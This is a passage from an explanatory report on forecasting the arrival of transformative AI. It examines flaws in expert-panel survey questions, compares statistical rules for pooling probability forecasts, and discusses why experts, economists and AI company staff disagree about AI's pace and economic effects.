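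The better answer depends on how the institute scores it. With squared errors, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 70² + 0.7 × 30² = 2,100 for an answer of 30% and 0.3 × 100² = 3,000 for an answer of 0%, so 30% is better. With absolute errors, the expected penalties are 42 and 30, so 0% is better. The institute uses squared errors for this question, which favours the average. But the average equals the panelist's probability only if the panel will be unanimous and right.

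| What a panelist who gives "rapid" a 30% chance expects of the panel | Average share choosing "rapid" | Most likely share |
|---|---|---|
| All choose it if it happens, none if it doesn't | 30% | 0% |
| 90% choose it if it happens, 20% if it doesn't | 41% | 20% |

People with the same belief about AI can therefore give answers anywhere from 0% to 41%. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, who worked through similar examples, adds that few people are likely to do this arithmetic in the middle of a survey. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and did not end with a reminder of what panelists had to estimate. Some panelists probably just gave their own probability of rapid progress. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted doing this.

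According to the published spread, the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 10% to 30%, so at most a quarter answered below 10%, and few can have arrived at 0%. That rules out the most extreme misreading of the figures, but not the others. A panelist who answered 20% could have been giving a personal probability, or predicting that a fifth of the panel would choose "rapid" whatever happened.

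By 2 December 2025, the institute had reworded its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers still defended asking about the panel, because they need questions they can score and people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that the question separates a stubborn person's own view from what they expect their peers to say. Someone who will always call progress rapid can still predict that most of the others won't. titotal replied that one number can't separate the two, because a panelist who answers 50% might be unsure about AI or might think that the panel will choose at random.

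titotal's proposed solution was to ask people directly for the probability of each scenario and add a separate question about the panel that researchers can score. This would cost each panelist a few extra minutes and would preserve everything Karger wants. Karger was on firmer ground in saying that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, which rest on many other questions, and titotal accepted this. But the new wording only corrects the description of the answers. It can't recover what panelists meant by them, so a funder shouldn't use the 23% as the probability of rapid progress by 2030.

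An IDEA discussion would have had a good chance of catching the problem before anyone gave a final answer. Once two people with the same view of AI had defended answers of 0% and 30%, the group would have seen that the question was flawed.

### How slow is the "slow" scenario?

Bouchard also criticizes the scenarios themselves. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can also resolve most customer complaints and write a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major label's, and robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists had no option for a world with much less progress than the slow scenario. Bouchard argues that calling so much progress "slow" could act as an anchor and pull answers upwards, since people tend to treat the lowest option as a reasonable minimum.

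One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected stagnation could choose "slow". The author also said that more scenarios would make the survey longer, and that other questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025.

Bouchard put the chance of AI having such abilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in 1,000, which now looks too low for software. In May 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people about three hours. But the criticism of the survey's design doesn't depend on Bouchard's own forecast. When the lowest option also has to cover every worse outcome, nobody can tell how much of the 28% for "slow" came from people who expected stagnation rather than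 the robots and songs in that scenario. Giving random halves of the panel different versions of the slow scenario would measure any anchoring. The report's author said the institute was running tests of framing but didn't mention this one.

### The 2026 dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's April and May 2026 dates for AGI came from a better-constructed metaprediction question. Respondents estimated the chance that a majority of the panel would agree, so nobody had to convert a share of votes into a probability.

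The answers still depend on how much panelists trust the panel. In an example from titotal that also applies here, someone thinks an event has a 23% chance of happening, that the panel will recognise it 90% of the time if it does, and that the panel will wrongly announce it 20% of the time if it doesn't. The chance of an announcement is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. With AGI, the panel could also err in the other direction, by being slow to agree and announcing AGI years after it arrived. The panel may also no longer exist in 2050.

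The institute's own summary again blurs the distinction between when AI reaches the bar and when a majority agrees that it has. A footnote describes the forecast as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms top human performance on most non-physical work. However, panelists forecast when a majority would agree, and the definition they saw set the bar at the 90th percentile of professionals.

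The experts gave an 80% chance of recognition before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, their median date was 2050 and their 25% date was 2039, which works out to roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039. The superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median date was 2047, so they reach roughly 40% three years earlier.

Multiplying separate medians is only approximate, and three invented panelists show how far off the result can be.

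| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the panelists' median overall chance is 27%. The difference comes mainly from C, who thinks AGI will either come soon or probably not come this century. With different panelists, the median overall chance could be above 40%. The institute could get the correct figure by multiplying each panelist's answers and then taking the median.

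The panel's dates look later than those in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. AI researchers in the survey gave HLMI an even chance by 2047, while the rough calculation puts the panel's even chance of AGI after 2050, even though the panel's AGI need not do physical work or be cheaper than people. The panel's definition is stricter in other ways, since the system must be on sale and a majority must agree that it qualifies. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, but forecasts differed little between professions at the launch, so the difference in questions probably explains more of the gap than the difference in participants.

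The same wave shows how a panel can track individuals' changes of mind. In both summer 2025 and spring 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These small rises concealed larger moves in both directions: about 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The comparison leaves out everyone who had stopped answering by 2026, and people who stay on a panel may come to think differently from those who leave.

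In the next two waves, from May to July 2026, panelists made several forecasts assuming slow or rapid AI progress by 2030, but did not update the AGI dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The following wave covered benefits. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid.

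Conditional forecasts like these are useful to a funder who already has a view on timing and wants to know how much depends on it. They also avoid the voting problem, because panelists are told which scenario to assume. But even the "slow" forecasts assume fairly capable AI, so they don't show what the experts would expect if progress stalled.

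## How are many answers combined into one forecast?

Suppose a funder asks three advisers for the chance that transformative AI arrives within ten years, and they answer 2%, 10% and 50%. The funder could weigh these answers informally, as Karnofsky did in 2016, or combine them by a stated rule, which is called pooling. The usual pooling rules give quite different results.

| Pooling rule | Result for 2%, 10% and 50% |
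|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 20.7% |
| Median | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 11.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with exponent 1.5 | 4.5% |

The choice between the mean and the extremized figure matters more for some grants than for others. A slow project that AI would make useless keeps 79% of its expected value using the mean and 95% using the extremized figure. An urgent project that is useful only if AI arrives within the ten years has an expected value proportional to the probability of that happening, so its expected value is more than four times as high using the mean as using the extremized figure.

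### The mean and the median

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people, here (2 + 10 + 50) / 3. The simplest argument for it applies when the funder believes that one of the three advisers has the right picture of AI progress but has no idea which. Each adviser then has a one in three chance of being right, so the overall chance of AI arriving is the average of their answers. *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the mean for someone who has to rely on experts without knowing which to trust.

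Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, defend the mean as a fair procedure. They cite a theorem from the early 1980s that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, averages with fixed weights (equal or unequal) are the only rules that meet two conditions. The group's probability for an event must depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, and if all the members hold the same opinions, the group must hold them too. The first condition means that nobody can shift the group's answer to one question by adding or removing other questions. But Dietrich and List don't think averaging makes the best use of the evidence behind people's opinions.

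One weakness of the mean is that it hardly responds to differences between small probabilities. If the most sceptical adviser said 0.02% instead of 2%, a hundredfold drop, the mean would fall only from 20.7% to 20.0%. Random error also pulls the mean towards 50%. Someone whose answer ought to be 2% can be too high by as much as 98 points but too low by at most two, so the errors don't cancel.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) measured the gains and losses from averaging, using forecasts from geopolitical tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. Its measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. Averaging the forecasts of people without training improved the expected score by about 0.07 by cancelling noise, but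 worsened it by about 0.02 by adding bias and losing information, for a net improvement of about 0.05.

The median is the middle answer, 10%. It works well for large surveys because it barely changes when a few people misread the question or type an extra zero. With three advisers, however, the combined forecast is just one person's answer. It would still be 10% if the other two had said 9% and 11%, or 0% and 99%.

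### Averaging the odds

The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three advisers' odds are 0.0204, 0.1111 and 1. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product, which is 0.131, and converting that back to a probability gives 0.131 / 1.131, or 11.6%. Some writers call this rule averaging the log odds.

On this scale, 2% and 0.02% are far apart, so if the sceptic gave the lower figure, the pooled forecast would fall from 11.6% to 2.7%. That is an advantage if the sceptic has good grounds for such confidence and a serious fault if not. A single adviser who says 0% forces the pooled answer to 0%, whatever the others think.

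Dietrich and List favour geometric pooling when everyone's opinions rest on the same information, partly because the group then gets the same result whether it pools before or after taking new evidence into account. Suppose all three advisers read a report that triples their odds. Their answers become 5.8%, 25% and 75%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 28.3%. Tripling the odds of the original pooled forecast of 11.6% also gives 28.3%. With the arithmetic mean, pooling the new answers gives 35.3%, but tripling the odds of the old average gives 43.9%.

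The geometric rule has its own inconsistency, which is the main complaint in *Average probabilities, not log odds*. The inconsistency can arise with two forecasters and three possible periods.

| Arrival of transformative AI | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 80% | 10% | 45% | 40% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 10% | 80% | 45% | 40% |
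| After 2060, or never | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

One of the three outcomes must happen, but the pooled probabilities add up to only 90%. An analyst could avoid this by pooling the chance of arrival by 2040 and the chance by 2060, then subtracting the first from the second. That would give the middle period 50% instead of 40%, so the combined forecast depends on how the analyst divides up the future.

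### Pushing the answer away from 50%

Extremizing means raising the pooled odds to a power above 1. With an exponent of 1.5, the advisers' pooled odds of 0.131 become 0.048, and the probability falls from 11.6% to 4.5%. A pooled probability above 50% would rise instead. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) develops a pooling formula in which a single parameter sets the strength of the extremizing, and applies it to forecasts from over 1,300 experts.

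Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give two reasons why this might help. The first is that it undoes the pull of random error towards 50%, though this applies only to the mean. The second, which applies to every rule in the table, is that people who know they are missing information sensibly keep their answers moderate, even though the group as a whole may have much of what each member lacks.

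Suppose three advisers all start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5. Each of them says 60%, so any average of their answers is also 60%. Someone who had all three pieces would multiply the odds by 1.5 three times and say 77%. The right exponent is therefore 3, the number of advisers. If all three had read the same report instead, there would be only one piece of evidence, 60% would be correct, and the right exponent would be 1. The case for extremizing weakens as people have more information in common.

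Tournament data fit this account. Baron and colleagues found the exponents that would have worked best in the first year of a forecasting tournament on international events. For the mean forecast, the best exponent was 2.43 among people who rated themselves as more expert on a question and 3.08 among the rest. For the median, the figures were 1.78 and 2.34. Experts needed less correction, presumably because they were missing less information. Extremizing improved the Brier score of the experts' mean forecast from 0.187 to 0.148, though the researchers chose the exponent after the outcomes were known. In later data, the best exponent was sometimes below 1 because people's forecasts were already too extreme.

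*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that the average forecast of a close team needs little extremizing, while forecasts from very different sources need a lot. In their 2022 analysis, Satopää and colleagues tested a more elaborate rule that estimates how much of the forecasters' disagreement comes from private information and extremizes accordingly. This rule was the most accurate of the statistical rules overall, but it was less accurate than a simpler average when nearly everyone in the group was on the same team.

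Most people who forecast AI read the same papers, try the same models and follow the same arguments, so the exponent used to extremize their combined forecast should probably be close to 1. Staff at AI companies, who see unreleased systems, are the clearest exception. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) proves within its model that extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to harm. This is some reason to extremize anyway, but it doesn't support a particular exponent such as 1.5.

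Extremizing is also a problem for long-range AI forecasts because raising the odds to a power pushes the answer away from 50%, when it should move away from whatever the advisers believed before they looked at their separate evidence. Suppose they all started at 10%. The sceptic's evidence then divided the odds by 5.4, the second adviser's left them unchanged, and the third's multiplied them by 9. Applying all three changes to the starting odds of 1 to 9 gives 15.5%, compared with 11.6% from the plain geometric mean and 4.5% from extremizing. Satopää and colleagues used 50% as the starting point in their tests because the tournament forecasters hadn't routinely reported one. That may be tolerable for their yes-or-no questions, which stayed open for at most 180 days, but there is no reason to think that people start at 50% on whether transformative AI will arrive by 2036.

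### Weighting people by their answers to test questions

All the rules so far give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's method, which he set out in a 1991 book, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst adds these questions from the same field, choosing ones whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. Experts give their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each quantity.

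With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true value below the 5% quantile, nine between there and the median, nine between the median and the 95% quantile, and one above it. Cooke's accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would deviate from this pattern by chance at least as much as the expert being scored. An expert who matches the pattern exactly scores 1, while one with five true values in each of the four ranges scores about 0.0001, because only ten fell between the 5% and 95% quantiles, where about 18 should have. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be accurate by giving enormous ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but anyone whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff gets no weight.

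The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. If the advisers who said 2%, 10% and 50% earned weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the pooled forecast would be 9.2%. With the weights reversed, it would be 33.2%.

This method works well if the test questions require the same skill as the real one, but such questions are hard to find for transformative AI. There are no past cases to ask about, and nobody can score a forecast for 2050 for decades. An analyst could ask about next year's benchmark scores or spending on chips, but someone who follows the news closely might answer those very well without any special insight into whether progress will continue for twenty years. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is building a record of short-range forecasts that analysts could use to set weights, though someone would first have to show that short-range accuracy carries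 over to long-range forecasts.

Weights based on past performance can work well when many questions have known answers. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 language-model forecasters into 16 comparison groups, some of them overlapping, and set aside the best forecaster in each. They learned weights for pairs of the remaining forecasters on one set of questions and tested them on another. In 11 groups, at least one combined pair of these weaker forecasters beat the best individual. Adding more models did not reliably improve the result. Every group had more than 1,000 shared subquestions with known outcomes, far more than anyone has for the arrival of AGI.

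*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which reports a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, found less benefit from combining forecasts. Combined forecasts were rarely more accurate than the best forecaster's own, and including weak forecasters often made them less accurate. Even pairing the best human with the best language model produced a less accurate ranking than the model alone. However, the researchers knew which forecaster was best only once the results were in. A funder with three advisers has to choose beforehand, and pooling their forecasts at least protects against choosing the worst adviser.

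### Combining whole timelines

Anyone combining whole timelines, rather than single probabilities, must make another choice. Suppose one expert spreads their probability evenly over 2030 to 2040, and another spreads theirs evenly over 2050 to 2070.

Averaging probabilities takes the mean of the chances the experts give for the same date. The early expert gives a 20% chance by 2032 and the late expert gives 0%, so the average reaches 10% in 2032. Averaging quantiles takes the mean of the dates at which the experts reach the same probability. The early expert reaches 10% in 2031 and the late expert in 2052, so the average reaches 10% at 2041.5.

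| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% date | 2032 | 2041.5 |
| 50% date | Any time from 2040 to 2050 | 2047.5 |
| 90% date | 2066 | 2053.5 |
| Average date | 2047.5 | 2047.5 |
| Chance of arrival by 2040 | 50% | 0% |
| Chance of arrival from 2040 to 2050 | 0% | 67% |

The two methods give the same average date but very different spreads. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that, in general, both methods give the same mean, and averaging quantiles always gives a narrower forecast than averaging probabilities.

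A narrower forecast can be better. Taylor and Meng note that averaging probabilities tends to widen the distribution, so the combined forecast can be too vague even when the experts are well calibrated. If one economist expects growth of 1% to 3% and another expects 2% to 4%, a combined range of 1.5% to 3.5% is reasonable, because they broadly agree and differ mainly in where they centre the range. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested the methods on forecasts of this kind, for economic growth and inflation.

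The two AI experts disagree much more deeply, and averaging their quantiles produces a forecast that neither would accept. One expert is sure that AI will arrive before 2040, and both are sure that it won't arrive in the 2040s, yet the averaged forecast puts no probability before 2040 and two thirds of it in the 2040s. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) checks quantile averages against data from 49 studies of expert judgement. In 28 of them, a standard statistical test at the 5% level would reject the claim that the averaged quantiles were accurate.

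The choice matters most to a funder who acts on the 10% date. Suppose a foundation in 2026 stops funding any project that has at least a 10% chance of being overtaken by AI before it matures. If it averages probabilities, it will turn down projects that need six years or more. If it averages quantiles, the same expert answers will lead it to fund anything that matures within about 15 years, including most doctorates, books and new research groups. For a funder worried about early arrival, averaging probabilities is safer because it preserves the early expert's warning.

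The geometric mean of odds does even worse with these two experts. The late expert's 0% keeps the pooled probability at 0% until 2040. Through the 2040s, one expert says 100% and the other says 0%, so the pooled probability is undefined.

### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts averages probabilities, but each respondent gives only three points on a timeline, so the team has to estimate the rest. Grace and colleagues do this by fitting a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that starts at zero on the date of the survey and rises towards 100%. One number sets the curve's shape and another sets how far it stretches into the future. For each respondent, the team chooses the two numbers that minimize the sum of the squared gaps in probability between the curve and the three answers. It then averages everyone's curves year by year. The average curve for HLMI, the question about every task,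 crosses 50% in 2047.

Some respondents answered "never", which the team entered as 100 million years. This does not distort an average of probabilities, because each such answer adds a value near zero in every year that matters. It would badly distort an average of dates, since a single "never" among 400 answers would add 250,000 years.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed AI Impacts' 2023 survey data and found that when the gamma curve couldn't match all three of a respondent's answers, it often matched two and missed the 10% or 90% answer by a wide margin. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor and attributed much of the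 problem to fitting by squared gaps, which treats an error of five percentage points near 99% as no worse than one near 50%.

A more flexible type of curve fixes this problem by passing through all three answers, but using it barely changed the combined forecast. Other standard curves and a better measure of fit also made little difference. Adamczewski does not fully understand why the errors have so little effect, but suggests that most of the fits were acceptable. The gamma curve therefore represents some individuals' beliefs poorly, but it isn't responsible for the survey's headline dates.

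### Where the reanalysis found large effects

Switching from the mean to the median had a much larger effect. The two already differ before anyone fits a curve, in the raw answers of people the survey asked for probabilities by fixed dates. FAOL is the question about every occupation.

| Milestone and date | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI by 2033 | 18% | 10% |
| HLMI by 2043 | 35% | 30% |
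| HLMI by 2063 | 55% | 50% |
| FAOL by 2033 | 6% | 0% |
| FAOL by 2043 | 12% | 2% |
| FAOL by 2073 | 25% | 10% |

A minority who expect AI soon raise the mean probability for early dates, while the median stays closer to the view of the more cautious majority. For distant dates, a minority of doubters lower the mean. Using the median therefore gives a narrower range of likely dates, and the two methods differ most at the earliest and latest dates. For this half of the sample, the date by which HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving is 2033 using the median and earlier using the mean.

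Opinion on FAOL is so divided that neither the mean nor the median describes it well. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of respondents giving probabilities near 0% and another near 100%. The mean falls between the clusters, where there are few respondents, and the median depends on which cluster is slightly larger.

Adamczewski could not apply the geometric mean of odds directly to the survey because, in almost every year, some of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, as with the two experts above. Adamczewski also tried limiting extreme answers before combining them. With limits of roughly 10% and 90%, the result came close to the arithmetic mean, so using the mean on this survey is much like treating everyone who says 0.1% as though they had said 10%. Adamczewski considers that too severe, especially as the survey itself asked for 10% and 90% dates. The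 geometric mean of odds can work for a small group with less extreme views. Atkinson, a co-author of a review of AI timelines by the research group Epoch AI, fitted gamma curves to a set of individual AGI forecasts and combined them with this method, which gave 10% by 2024, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2104.

The reanalysis also offers a new headline, which combines the answers about tasks and occupations, giving each question equal weight.

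| Version | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues published 2116 as the 50% date for FAOL, slightly later than in Adamczewski's table.)

Adamczewski notes that, for each question on its own, the old and new statistical methods give very similar 50% dates, so nearly all of the 26-year move from 2047 to 2073 must come from adding the occupation answers. Adamczewski adds them because people quote the survey selectively. Of seven articles that cited either result, six gave only the earlier HLMI date and none gave only the FAOL date. That is a fair complaint, but a blend of two contradictory answers isn't necessarily more accurate than either.

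Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean. The median is mainly convenient, since taking the median of the probabilities gives the same curve as taking the median of the dates. This removes the need to choose between probabilities and dates, a choice that made the difference between 2032 and 2041.5 in the example of the two experts.

Adamczewski's firmest recommendation is to show how widely people disagree. The published charts have a narrow band around the average curve, which readers can mistake for the range of opinion. The band shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, and it shrinks as more people respond, even if they disagree just as much. In the combined data, the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. Adamczewski would also replace the single 50% date with the 20% and 80% dates.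 A funder that acts on the 10% date needs an earlier point on the curve than either of these. Because the data and code are public, it can calculate that date using both the mean and the median and see whether its decision changes.

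## Why do informed people disagree, and does discussion help?

An average date of 2050 can come from advisers who all say 2050 but are very unsure, or from advisers who are each confident of a different date. Suppose three foundations each consult two advisers. The table shows each adviser's date followed by a standard deviation, which measures how widely the adviser spreads their probability around that date.

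| Foundation | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | Average date | Variance from uncertainty | Variance from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2050 ± 10 years | 2050 ± 10 years | 2050 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 2040 ± 0 years | 2060 ± 0 years | 2050 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 2043 ± 7 years | 2057 ± 7 years | 2050 | 49 | 49 |

The total variance is the average of the advisers' own variances (the squares of their standard deviations) plus the variance of their dates. The three foundations get the same average date and almost the same total variance, but their next steps should differ. The advisers at A agree with each other, so only new evidence about AI would narrow their forecast. At least one adviser at B is badly wrong, so B would gain a lot from finding out why its advisers differ. C needs both new evidence and an explanation of why its advisers differ.

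### How much of the variation is disagreement?

Murphy and colleagues fitted a probability curve to the three quantiles given by each expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, then pooled the curves. Across all the questions that asked for quantiles, the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance in the pooled curves and differences between experts for 51%.

A median forecast doesn't show how uncertain each expert is or how much the experts disagree. For the share of American working hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, the median forecast was 18%, and the median expert's range ran from 9% to 28%. But a quarter of the experts gave a central forecast of 9% or less, and another quarter gave 30% or more. When the experts' forecasts are pooled, the middle half of the distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. Planning around the median expert's range would ignore the chance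 that a different expert is right.

Disagreement's share of the variation in forecasts can rise or fall as the forecasts look further ahead. It rose from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030 in the working-hours forecasts, but fell from 59% for 2027 to 52% for 2040 in forecasts of how much of the revenue from new drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI.

The overall split is rough. Panelists gave only three quantiles, so the variance depends on the shape the researchers assumed for the rest of each curve. If the experts are overconfident, their own uncertainty should make up more than 49% of the variance. The questions covered measurable things such as investment and benchmark scores, so the split for the date of AGI could be quite different.

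### Do some groups expect AI sooner?

Murphy and colleagues compared the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, two groups at a time, on every forecast where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. At the 5% threshold they used, chance alone would produce about 20. This gives little support to the common view that economists expect much less AI progress than industry staff do.

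The panel's results rule out large differences between professions, but not differences as big as the one between experts and the public. If a random expert were paired with a random member of the public, the expert would forecast more progress about 58% of the time. A rough calculation suggests that, with around 70 people in each profession, a single comparison between professions would miss a gap of that size more than half the time.

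At the launch, the superforecasters' answers were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' on 69% of forecasts. The superforecasters predicted less progress on 26% and more on 4%. For example, the median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. The superforecasters were more optimistic about AI-discovered drugs, expecting them to earn 45% of the revenue from new drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

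The leaders of AI companies expect much faster progress than the panel does. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and one of the three researchers Karnofsky consulted before the 2016 decision, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' dates as 2026 to 2029, but they also quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in August 2025 gave a range of five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035. The panel's median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, is 2050, 15 years after the end of Hassabis's range.

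Part of this gap arises because the leaders made informal remarks without a fixed definition of AGI, while the panel's question requires a majority of panelists to agree that AGI exists. The rest may arise because company leaders see systems before the public does, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously. It may also arise because they need to attract investors, or because people who expect AI soon are more likely to found an AI company.

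Sacher, Cotter and three colleagues (2026) wrote *The AI expectations gap* for Anthropic, comparing the company's staff with the public. In August 2026, they surveyed 1,334 employees and 10,980 American adults, asking both groups mostly the same questions.

| Answer | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
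| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

The two groups held similar views of what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about what comes next. The last row points to one possible reason, since people who have watched AI cut a task from four hours to one may find further gains easier to imagine. Many jobs at Anthropic also involve software, where AI is unusually strong, so people's answers about their own work partly reflect the kind of work they do. The kind of work can't explain the difference in their answers about a Nobel-level discovery, because both groups were asked about the same event.

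The survey compared Anthropic's staff only with the public, so it doesn't show whether the staff differ from outside experts. The panel's industry group doesn't show this either, because only about a quarter of its members worked for one of five leading AI companies.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about its effects?

Two people can expect the same AI systems in 2030 and still disagree about what those systems will do to the economy. The economist Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tested that claim in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) and reached the opposite conclusion.

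Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. The team contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% finished. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the team weighted the responses to correct for this. Open Philanthropy funded this study as well.

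Respondents forecast economic growth and other outcomes, first overall and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and is as cheap and reliable as they are. As in the panel's first wave, respondents also estimated the probability that a group of experts would choose each scenario. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

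| Group | Annual growth to 2030 if AI progress is rapid | Annual growth in 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists' overall forecast for growth to 2030 was 2.5% a year, so they expected even rapid progress to add less than a percentage point to annual growth. Karger and colleagues divided the variation in the economists' growth forecasts into four parts.

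| Source of variation in forecasts of growth to 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the effects of AI therefore accounts for over 50 times as much variance as disagreement about its pace. That ratio exaggerates the contrast because variance squares every difference. Disagreement about effects typically moves an economist's growth forecast by about 0.6 percentage points, while disagreement about pace moves it by less than 0.1.

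The economists disagree about the pace of AI. The middle half of them put the probability of the slow scenario between 17% and 60%. But this hardly affects their growth forecasts, because they don't expect growth to differ much between scenarios. If they thought rapid progress would bring growth of 20%, the same disagreement about its probability would make their growth forecasts differ widely.

The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which of those two will happen gets counted as disagreement about effects. The economists' median growth forecasts for the two were 2.0% and 2.6%, too small a difference to change the conclusion. The rapid scenario is a more serious problem because it includes both people who expect AI barely to reach it and people who expect AI to go far beyond it. The difference between their growth forecasts would also count as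 disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues accept that people may have pictured different systems. They think the effect was limited because, judging by the written reasons, most people who departed from the description did so in the same direction, expecting faster cognitive progress and slower robotics.

The Anthropic survey appears to support Cunningham. Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. The groups differed in how much they thought AI would be able to do. Both studies' findings can be right, because the Anthropic survey compared the company's staff with the public, while the other study looked for disagreement among economists.

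Anthropic also put each group's answers into its own economic model, which gave median growth in 2030 of 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. These are the model's outputs, not the respondents' own forecasts. When Karger and colleagues asked a different sample of the public directly, the median forecast was 2.4% annual growth to 2030. Much of the 17.1% may therefore come from the model's assumptions about how saved time turns into output, which is what the economists disagree about.

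For a funder, the question is therefore both when AI will reach a certain ability and how large its effects will be. Under Karnofsky's rough definition, AI is transformative only if its effects rival those of the industrial revolution. An economist who expects growth of 3.3% in the rapid scenario could agree with Amodei about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still expect transformative AI decades later.

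### How far did discussion move people?

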